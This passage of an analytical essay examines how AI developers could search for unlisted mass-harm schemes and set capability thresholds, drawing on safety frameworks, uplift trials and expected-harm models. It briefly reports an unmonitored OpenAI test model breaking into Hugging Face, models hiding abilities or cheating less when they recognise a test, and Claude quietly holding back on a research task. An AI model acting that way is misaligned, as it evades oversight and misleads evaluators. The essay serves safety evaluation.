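| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | Often passes |

It is unclear whether a scheme counts as net new if it needs only common materials and the AI system's whole contribution is to point it out. Someone with the tools of 2021 could have carried it out, but only if they had known how. The ambiguity matters because Bostrom's "easy nukes" would be schemes of this kind. OpenAI could resolve it by saying that ignorance counts as a barrier.

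OpenAI's criteria apply to whole areas of capability, so a chemical scheme that nobody had described would still belong to an area that OpenAI already tracks. But the thresholds within that area also leave a gap. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help with *known* biological or chemical threats. It reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. A crude new method that a novice could follow does not clearly meet either description.

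OpenAI also has Research Categories for dangers that don't meet the criteria for its main list, but somebody has to name those dangers too. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the main list to these categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If nuclear weapons can be removed because they are hard to measure, a danger that nobody has described is unlikely to be added.

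The wording of the criteria dates from April 2025. The framework was still in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 because the framework no longer fits the systems the company builds.

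OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* included plans for a dedicated workstream to identify new categories of risk, which it called "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on OpenAI's own research and on advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government. Advisers may well mention a new danger, but relying on them is weaker than assigning someone to look for one. A revised framework could restore the dedicated workstream.

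The five criteria are a reasonable way to decide what to measure before every release, because tests take time and nobody can set a threshold for something they can't measure. They are a bad way to decide what to search for, so a developer should fund the search separately, put a named person in charge of it, and allow a serious finding to be added to the list before anyone has built a test for it.

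### What developers promise and what Europe requires

Other developers promise even less. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every framework scored between 0 and 10 per cent on identifying unknown risks. A score of 10 per cent means that the developer barely acknowledges the matter. Amazon and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, indicate that red teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve commits to a process for finding new kinds of danger.

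The median overall score was 18 per cent. A developer that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would reach 54 per cent, but almost no existing commitments cover unknown risks. Nine of the twelve developers monitor between two and four kinds of risk, and most do not explain why they chose those. None of them commits to updating its threat models with what red teamers find, so a developer could discover a new danger and not add it to its list.

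Stelling and colleagues scored written promises and did not examine what developers do. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but its framework did not mention the practice, and outsiders can't tell whether it continued. The study also used Anthropic's policy from before its February 2026 rewrite. The low scores are therefore good evidence that outsiders can't hold these developers to searching for unlisted threats, but weaker evidence that no searches take place.

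California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This gives developers a reason to carry out any search they promise in the framework, but also a reason not to promise one.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to things such as public health and safety. A provider can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Signatories must also follow a process to identify other systemic risks their model could create, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

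The Code requires developers to look beyond the list, but largely lets them judge how hard to look. A signatory could review published research, hold a meeting and record that it found no further risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the European and Californian rules, has a section on identifying systemic risks. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework, it named the same four areas of risk that the Code lists.

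A smaller developer could start from the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a free template by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The template is based mainly on the Code, but METR warns that it may not fully comply. A developer using it would begin the assessment by identifying risks, then analyse them.

### What an empty search shows

Suppose that 60 teams search independently and none finds a scheme. If each search has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − *p*)^60. With *p* at 5 per cent, this is a little under 5 per cent. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the next search of the same kind has at most about a 5 per cent chance of success. Statisticians use the rule of three to approximate this upper bound as 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes.

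That bound applies to a single further search, but users may make thousands. If *p* were one in 1,000, a thousand further searches would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The developer would need about 3,000 searches that find nothing to bring the bound down to one in 1,000.

The calculation also assumes that the searches are independent. Suppose the 60 searches came from six teams, and each team's ten searches relied on the same training and hunches, so that all ten would succeed or fail together. The developer would in effect have six searches, and the exact upper bound would be 39 per cent. If all 60 were runs of one model with one blind spot, they would count as a single search, and the bound would be 95 per cent, which is worthless. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a model may also conceal what it can do, in which case all its runs could find nothing for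 the same reason.

When searches do find something, the overlap between them gives a rough idea of how much remains. Say two teams examine the same program for flaws. One finds 40 and the other finds 50, with 10 on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 50, or a fifth, so it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws. If its 40 flaws are a fifth of the total, there are about 200. Together the teams found 80 different flaws, which leaves about 120. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

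Shared blind spots make this figure too low. If both teams use the same tools, they will tend to find the same easy flaws. If both find 20 of the same flaws, the estimated total falls to 100 and the number remaining to 30, although the program hasn't changed. Flaws that neither team could recognise do not affect the estimate. The estimate is too high if the teams divide the program between them, because they will then find few of the same flaws even if the program has few flaws.

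If a developer has two teams search separately for cheap destructive schemes, they will hopefully find none, which leaves no overlap to measure. The developer can instead compare the teams' near misses, which are ideas that would work except for one hurdle, such as a material that nobody can buy. If each team lists many near misses but only a few appear on both lists, there are probably many more that neither team found. Any near miss could become a working scheme if its hurdle disappeared.

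The developer can test the searchers more directly by checking whether they find schemes that it already knows and has kept from them. Suppose they find 12 out of 20, and would find an undiscovered scheme at the same rate of 60 per cent. If the developer initially put the chance that such a scheme exists at 5 per cent, a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 2 per cent. These figures are invented, and 60 per cent is probably too high, because somebody has already thought of every scheme in the test.

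All of these estimates become less reliable as models get stronger. In Firefox, for example, any total calculated from the earlier discoveries would have covered only flaws that the earlier models could find. The same model can also get better at searching as people improve the tools and techniques around it, so OpenAI treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. When a search finds nothing, a developer should therefore record how long it took and which model, tools and people were involved, and repeat it when any of these improves substantially.

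### Who should search

After a successful search, a few more people know how to cause mass harm. This is a serious objection to searching at all. It is strongest when the developer intends to keep the system to itself, since few other people could then use it to make the same discovery. It is weaker just before a release to millions of users, who will together try far more ideas than the developer could.

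A rough calculation with made-up figures shows how a developer might compare the two risks. Suppose that a search has a 2 per cent chance of finding a scheme, and that a discovered scheme has a 5 per cent chance of leaking. The search then creates a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak. If users would find half of those schemes after release, skipping the search leaves a 1 per cent chance that a user finds one, though most users who did would mean no harm. The comparison also assumes that the developer would hold the system back if the search found a scheme, because otherwise the search only adds risk.

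The developer's own staff know the system best, but their employer loses money if they find a reason to delay it. Few frameworks provide much protection against that pressure. Stelling and colleagues found nothing about internal audit in seven of the twelve frameworks, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like a chief risk officer's. Outside specialists have less to lose from bad news and bring different knowledge, which makes shared blind spots less likely, but each of them is another person who could leak a discovery. A government has to do at least part of the search for nuclear weapons threats, because only people with access to classified information can judge the leads properly.

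Several small teams that don't talk to one another are better than one large team. Their searches are closer to independent, and if one team finds a scheme, the others don't learn it. One trusted coordinator can compare the teams' lists to measure the overlap and decide which leads need review.

AI agents can do some of the searching more cheaply. Using them reduces the risk that people will talk about what they find, but agents leave records that someone could steal, and they need close supervision. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The monitoring is meant to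 raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. A developer that tells a model to look for destructive schemes should monitor it at least as closely and run it on machines with no outside connection.

Searchers should stop well before they have a working design, because the developer only needs to know that an idea is serious enough to justify restricting the system. The developer can set the stopping point in advance, such as when two reviewers agree that only one real obstacle remains. It should also decide beforehand whom to tell about a discovery and what to say in public if it must delay a release, since even a hint can prompt other people to search, as Ted Taylor's did.

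## Measuring capability without a known scheme to test for

A developer can test for the abilities that someone would need for almost any scheme, even though it can't test for help with a scheme that nobody has described. To gauge whether a student could find a flaw in hotel locks that nobody has noticed, for example, the locksmith school can hand the student an unfamiliar lock and see how far they get.

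Someone pursuing an unlisted scheme would need original research to find the idea, planning to turn it into steps, troubleshooting when a step failed and, if they were a beginner, a good deal of guidance. Developers can use harmless tasks to measure how well an AI system provides each of these. They can test research with problems that scientists solved after the system's training data ended, so that it can't recall the answers. They can test planning with a long project that has a fixed budget and a few hidden obstacles, and troubleshooting by describing a failed experiment and asking what went wrong. Guidance takes longer to test, because beginners have to attempt real work with the system while a similar group attempts the same work without it.

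In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. They produced a credible design in about three years, but they knew from the start that such a weapon was possible. A system tested on solved problems can likewise assume that an answer exists, so its success overstates how well it would do when nobody knows whether there is one.

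A high score is also hard to interpret because customers want the same abilities for medicine and engineering. A low score is more useful, because a system that can't do the general work probably can't do the dangerous work either.

### Tripwires and limit evals

Karnofsky (2024) builds a method on this reasoning in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He uses "tripwire" to mean a capability threshold that marks a serious risk of catastrophe. The developer commits in advance to delay a system that crosses the threshold until the safeguards are in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company's own commitments of this kind pushed it to build better classifiers, but that other hopes for them did not work out.

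Karnofsky's six tripwires include the ability to advise a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon as well as a human expert could, and the ability to do the work of a leading AI company's researchers. He ties each tripwire to a plausible threat model, which leaves out unlisted schemes just as OpenAI's criteria do. But he also uses the AI research tripwire as a warning sign for the many different risks that AI systems might create if they could do research on their own. That makes it the most useful of the six for unlisted schemes. It is still imperfect, because AI research happens on computers and gives quick results, while chemistry research often doesn't.

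A limit eval is the hardest test of a relevant ability that anyone could practically run within a year or so. Karnofsky's example tests whether a system can guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, so developers mostly run easier ones. Failure on an easier test can still be reassuring if a system would need to pass it to have a realistic chance of passing the limit eval. For instance, a system that can't work out why a routine experiment failed is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through months of harder work.

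Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance its system could do that coaching. A system with the ability would fail the easier test 5 per cent of the time, and a system without it would fail 80 per cent of the time. If the system fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 1.5 per cent. If it passes, the chance rises to about 54 per cent, which is a reason to run a harder test.

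Once a system passes the limit eval, there is no harder test to run. The system might still lack the dangerous capability, because helping someone in a controlled test is easier than helping them in the real world. Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the system has the capability, and act accordingly.

A limit eval for unlisted schemes would have to test discovery as well as coaching. A developer could give several small teams the system, six months, a modest budget and a harmless goal that nobody has reached cheaply, such as making a certain dye from supermarket ingredients. Other teams would pursue the same goal without the system. If the teams with the system kept finding cheap methods that the others missed, the developer would have good reason to think the system could help people find cheap methods of other kinds.

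### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams and novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because its specific advice saved even experts substantial time, but that it had not crossed CB-2.

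A model used to meet the CB-2 threshold if it could "significantly help" such a team. It must now be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts the team would need, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The new wording took effect on 26 May 2026 in version 3.3 of Anthropic's safety framework, and the company applied it in the Risk Report it published on 14 August. Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The reasoning seems to be that a well-funded team can already buy equipment and read the literature, and lacks only a few people with very rare skills. A model that saves the team time without replacing those people would then make much less difference.

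The Next Web points out that a model can now give significant uplift and still fall short of the threshold. Reviewing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no others. He also thinks developers should need much stronger grounds to loosen a rule, especially when a decision that depends on it is pending. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out two days after the change. Opus 4.8 probably did not need the new wording, since Anthropic concluded that it did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. The change mattered more for the stronger Mythos 5. In thezvi's reading, the evidence showed a good deal of uplift from Mythos 5, but Anthropic discounted that uplift, partly because the model had weak strategic judgement, while still imposing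 very strict classifiers on biology.

The new wording is too narrow for unlisted schemes. A hint can be enough, as Ted Taylor's was, even if it doesn't replace an expert. As thezvi argues, an attacker may lack only one thing, and a single conversation might supply it. Neither of Anthropic's two thresholds covers a cheap new method that a beginner could follow, because CB-1 covers beginners with known weapons and CB-2 covers experts with novel ones. OpenAI's thresholds leave the same gap.

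*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes extra warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks attackers face. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly names three technical barriers, including discovery, that make a biological attack by a lone person very unlikely, and proposes capability thresholds to show when AI is weakening them. Measuring barriers suits unlisted schemes better, because a developer can assess which barriers its system lowers without knowing what anyone would do after getting past them.

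### Beginners in a laboratory

The best direct evidence on AI guidance for beginners comes from a randomised trial with 153 participants, apparently the one that the War on the Rocks essay mentions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks modelled on recreating a virus. The staff told them what to achieve but not how. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, though GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

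Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce that difference, and it could also hide a real benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with the models.

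There were signs of a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or more than doubled the chance of success, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after low success rates had weakened their planned one, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight.

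Many people expect laboratory work to stop beginners because it depends on tacit knowledge, or skills that are hard to put into writing. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this assumption. It cites the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The trial's results partly support both views. Beginners found growing cells, which supposedly requires a mentor, much easier than the researchers had expected, even without models, but assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder.

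Hong and colleagues gave participants only known tasks, supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole project. The trial is mildly reassuring about whether mid-2025 models could coach beginners through an unlisted scheme that needs laboratory work of similar difficulty. It gives no evidence about whether models could help find a scheme, or help carry out one that needs no laboratory.

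### Beginners at a computer

Models helped far more with work that people could do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of tests that bear on biological weapons to 57 people with little biology experience. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using only the internet and using the internet with several models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each typically did one long task under one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

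Zhang and colleagues report that people with models were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. On a virology troubleshooting test, beginners with models scored 28 per cent, beginners without them scored 5 per cent, and experts without AI help scored 22 per cent. The assisted beginners also beat the experts on two of the other three tests with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so the comparison probably favours the beginners. The written results also depend on just ten people.

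Models did not help on a long virology design task for which everyone received the key research paper. People with models scored 53 per cent, and people without them scored 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is shaky. They suspect that models normally help people find the right literature, and that handing out the paper removed that advantage. If they are right, a model could help a lot with an unlisted scheme if the pieces are scattered across papers that nobody has connected, but only a little if nobody has published them.

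Someone can get much better at answering questions about laboratory work while hardly improving at the work itself, so a developer shouldn't treat a written test as a measure of the ability to do physical work. But some unlisted schemes, such as an attack on poorly defended infrastructure, might consist mostly of computer work. For those, the larger gains that Zhang and colleagues found are the better guide, even though their questions were about biology.

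### GPT-6.2 Astra before its release

Both studies used mid-2025 models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, received access on 26 October, reported early findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. This schedule was too short for a trial like Hong's, so SecureBio tested the model without beginners.

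GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that Zhang and colleagues used. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored about three points lower, and experts score about 22 per cent. The new model did slightly better than its predecessor on one other knowledge test and worse on two, so SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological ability. The scores leave out questions that the model refused to answer, so they indicate what it knows rather than what ordinary users can get from it.

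Two tests came closer to measuring the general abilities an unlisted scheme would need, because the model had to plan and carry out long pieces of work. In the first, it rebuilt published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. A version without biological safeguards scored between 78 and 107 per cent across the tasks, sometimes beating the published results. The second tested whether the model could get orders for dangerous DNA past the software that sellers use to screen them. The model scored 70 per cent, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 73. This is a reason to worry about relying on screening laws to block undiscovered biological schemes, although sellers may have other checks.

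SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused just 2 per cent of requests in the screening test with its classifiers turned off. Earlier models had refused every request under the same conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused them all. Every version with the full set of safeguards had also refused every request. The fix made the model less willing to help with a listed danger but did not remove the ability, which somebody could still use for a purpose that neither the model nor a classifier recognised as dangerous.

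The assessment supports the conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra is about as capable in biology as GPT-6 Astra, but it can't show that the model is too weak to help someone find a new scheme. Rebuilding a published tool isn't the same as inventing one, but a model that does it this well has passed a test that weaker models would have failed.

### How tests go wrong

Weak prompting makes a system look less capable than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the people using them. On one molecular biology test, for example, models scored 49 per cent, while beginners using them scored 25 per cent. Refusals don't seem to explain the gap, since about 90 per cent of participants with models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. Participants in the laboratory trial had only four hours of training with models, and 40 per cent of those who had models never uploaded an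 image. Participants who used models more were no more successful at growing cells.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If the model does better alone than with people, a more skilled user could probably get more out of it. Poor prompting makes a failed test much less reassuring. In the earlier example, a capable system would fail the easier test only 5 per cent of the time. If poor prompting raises that to 40 per cent, the chance that a system has the dangerous ability despite failing the test rises from 1.5 per cent to 11 per cent.

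A saturated test has the opposite problem. Nearly every new model passes it, so a pass no longer separates dangerous systems from the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores nearly three times as high as experts on the virology test, so another three points would reveal little about how much it could help an attacker. Most of the harder tests that remain need people, and a developer can't repeat a long human trial for every new version the way it can rerun an automated test overnight. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes how much Anthropic's finding about novel weapons depends on tests that need people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that its reviewers know of dates from May 2026.

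A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Thezvi's review describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early copy of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. On one set of coding tasks, the copy cheated much less when the researchers presented the tasks as a test for cheating, and its written reasoning often explained why. The experiment measured behaviour, not ability, but a model could hide an ability in the same way.

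In another case from the review, closer to the search for novel schemes, Anthropic asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude was willing to improve known methods but avoided inventing new ones, and staff noticed only three days later, when someone read its notes. A model that did this in a test of its ability to devise new schemes would score well on known dangers and badly on the ability the developer most wanted to measure. Developers should read the model's working as well as its score. They can also set harmless problems of equal difficulty and treat a much lower score on the dangerous-sounding ones as a sign that the model is holding back.

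Results also go out of date. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools trained on biological data make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, which was one of the things their participants' models often got wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift for each new model from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, using a formula fitted to earlier human trials:

*U* ≈ β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + βₙ*B*ₙ

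Here *U* is performance with the model divided by performance without it, each *B* is a benchmark score, and each β is that benchmark's weight, fitted to past trials. Developers would run new human trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a limit. This would save a lot of time, but there are few good trials to fit the weights to. The formula also stops working when the benchmarks saturate, because a score near 100 per cent can't rise much further even if uplift does.

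### When a result supports ruling out

A developer can rule out a capability when a system that had it would almost certainly have done better on the test. Skilled users must have tried hard to draw the capability out, with good tools and a version of the system that doesn't refuse. The test must also measure something the dangerous work requires, and the released version must be no more capable than the tested one.

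The result must also be precise enough to rule out a worrying amount of uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues say that a developer claiming safety should set a limit in advance and show that the likely range of uplift lies below it, rather than rely on a finding of "no significant difference". They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and want trials large enough to detect such an effect 95 per cent of the time. The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial rules out a fivefold increase on a typical task for beginners with little training using mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

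The ratio *U* can't be calculated if nobody can do the task without the system, because its denominator is then zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat infinite uplift as a flag for the closest scrutiny. The baseline is always zero for an undiscovered scheme, so a developer should set its limit on how often people with the system succeed at a harmless equivalent, such as the search for a cheap dye. If no team succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound on that rate.

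General tests can come close to ruling out that a weak system could help with schemes the testers haven't listed. If the system fails at basic research and troubleshooting in many fields, even with expert users, it is very unlikely to help anyone discover a new way to cause mass harm. It might still provide a useful hint by chance, as a library book might.

The developers of the most capable systems can no longer make that argument, at least in biology. They can sometimes argue that a new model adds little risk because it is no more capable than one already in use, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.8. This second argument depends on how good the assessment of the older model was, and it fails if the new model is cheaper, reaches more people or has weaker safeguards. Otherwise the developer has to say it could not rule the capability out. Anthropic could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4 in 2025,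 and turned on stronger protections as a precaution. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that the model had produced 2.53-fold uplift in a trial.

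## Estimating expected harm and setting thresholds

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability still has to judge how much harm it might lead to. It can turn the four questions about cheap destructive schemes into numbers and multiply them:

expected deaths per year = *E* × *A* × *S* × *L*

*E* is the chance that a scheme exists and people could find it. *A* is the chance that, if so, the system gives decisive help, meaning help without which nobody would have found the scheme or carried it out. *S* is the chance that in a given year someone with that help tries the scheme and succeeds despite the safeguards. *L* is the number of people a successful attempt would kill.

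With invented values of 0.02 for *E*, 0.1 for *A*, 0.05 for *S* and 1,000,000 for *L*, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. The first three values multiply to a one in 10,000 chance each year of a million deaths, so in almost every year nobody would die.

If *E* is 0.002 instead, the result falls to 10 deaths a year, and if *E* is 0.2, it rises to 1,000. A tenfold error in any other value would change the result just as much, so a developer can improve the estimate most by narrowing the values it is least sure of. If it knows *A* to within a factor of two, but *E* could be ten times too high or too low, even perfect capability tests would leave a hundredfold range in the result. Developers promise much work on *A* and almost none on *E*, which is a reason to spend more on open-ended searches.

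But more research is worth doing only if it could change what the developer does. If the developer won't accept more than 5 expected deaths a year, the whole range from 10 to 1,000 is too high, and a slightly better estimate of *E* won't change its decision. The developer would do better to work on *S*, which it can lower itself. Safeguards that cut *S* from 0.05 to 0.0025 would bring the central estimate down to 5 deaths a year.

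### Why the values move together

Multiplying the values is correct only if each one is conditional on bad answers to the earlier questions, but people tend to estimate each value separately. For example, a developer might take *S* from tests in which its classifiers blocked nearly every request about known weapons. But *S* applies to cases where the system has just helped someone with an unlisted scheme, which the classifiers may miss.

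Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In one, the system is very good at unfamiliar problems, so *A* is 0.19, and its users are also good at avoiding notice, so *S* is 0.09. In the other, *A* and *S* are both 0.01. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.05, but the expected harm is 172 deaths a year instead of 100, because the high values occur together.

*E* and *A* are also linked, because the system has more chances to come across a scheme if many undiscovered ones exist. *L* can work in either direction. A scheme that almost anyone could carry out might kill fewer people each time, but others would learn how to do it from the first attack.

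### Working back from harm to a threshold

A developer can also use the formula to set a threshold. If it will accept at most 10 expected deaths a year and keeps the other invented values, *A*, the chance of decisive help, must not exceed 10 ÷ (0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000,000), or 1 per cent.

That would be hard to check. Suppose the developer uses the success rate in a harmless test, such as the search for a cheap dye, as a stand-in for *A*. By the rule of three, about 300 independent teams would have to fail before the developer could say that the rate was below 1 per cent. If better safeguards cut *S* tenfold, the limit on *A* would rise to 10 per cent, and 30 failures would be enough. The threshold therefore depends on the developer's release plans as well as the system's capabilities.

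*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to listed dangers. It calls for a minimum threshold that all developers share and outsiders can check. Companies' thresholds describe different things, so the paper starts from expected harm as a common unit.

For cyberattacks, they divide the harm into ten pathways, from bulk phishing to attacks on national infrastructure. They calculate the yearly harm from each by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss per success. They then estimate how much harm AI adds. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, a 10 per cent success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds 20 per cent more attempts and that 12 per cent of these succeed, which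 adds $19.2 billion. This estimate leaves out any help the model gives existing phishers. If their success rate also rose to 12 per cent, the added harm would be $35.2 billion.

Over all ten pathways, the model adds $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use it over the internet. Anterola and colleagues multiply this by a number for each way of releasing the model:

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
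|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, over the internet | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Near 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from Californian and New York law, where it refers to damage from a single incident. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under open access to keep the totals below that figure.

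Anterola and colleagues say that the multipliers are their own guesses. Some look doubtful. For example, they imply that filters remove a larger share of the harm from state-backed attackers than from petty criminals, which seems backwards. The analysis is useful for working out what auditors should ask. A developer that claims trusted access makes its model safe should be able to show how often impostors pass its identity checks, how often users defeat its filters, and how well it protects the model from theft.

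### A minimum for cyberattacks

As a minimum, Anterola and colleagues propose a test that is simpler than the harm model. A developer would run its model several times on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise completely. If the model's rate of full success is distinguishable from zero, the developer would need stronger safeguards. Before the test, the developer must fix the number of runs and set a limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The limit matters because models get further with more tokens, and researchers have not found a point where this stops.

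The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run, but with the chosen method a single success always meets this requirement. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. Applying the rule after one success is defensible, since it proves that the model can do the task, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and an 87 per cent chance in a hundred.

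The minimum also doesn't follow from the harm estimate. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model that never completes the simulation still adds about $49.9 billion in harm a year, mostly by helping with phishing and other common crimes. A model would therefore cross a $1 billion threshold long before it could complete the simulation. They acknowledge that the minimum would stand without the dollar figures, and justify it on the grounds that no model completed the simulation before 2026, so the first success marks a real change.

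Leading developers have already passed that point. GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs in April 2026, and Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose higher steps for models that find software flaws on their own and for models that can break into well-defended targets. The higher steps matter more for current systems, while the lowest step is mainly useful for developers that are catching up.

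### What is missing for biology

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues count casualties instead of dollars and divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If one stage has a 1 per cent chance, the whole attack has at most a 1 per cent chance, however much AI helps with the rest. But an attacker may have several ways to get through a stage. Three independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 27 per cent chance that at least one works, so a model that includes only one route will underestimate the attack's chance of success.

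They don't set a minimum because they lack the inputs. No test covers the whole chain, still separates strong models from weak ones, and is trusted by several companies. Nobody has published expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. Anthropic's trials come closest, but outsiders can't repeat them. In them, Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores 1.97-fold, just under the company's twofold warning level, and its successor then seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the apparent drop may be noise.

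Better data would help only to a limited extent. Cybersecurity researchers can correct a bad estimate when they see how many attacks succeed, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts may never be able to check their estimates this way.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a biological threshold would look like. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates in thousands of simulations to reflect their uncertainty. A model would cross the threshold if, say, at least one simulation in ten showed the chance of a successful attack doubling, and if the increase came from the hands-on stages. That last condition could be a mistake for an unlisted scheme, which may be cheap because it has no difficult hands-on stage.

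Their threshold for AI research suits unlisted schemes better because it needs no account of how harm would occur. A developer would cross it if AI made progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks:

*r* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) ÷ (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

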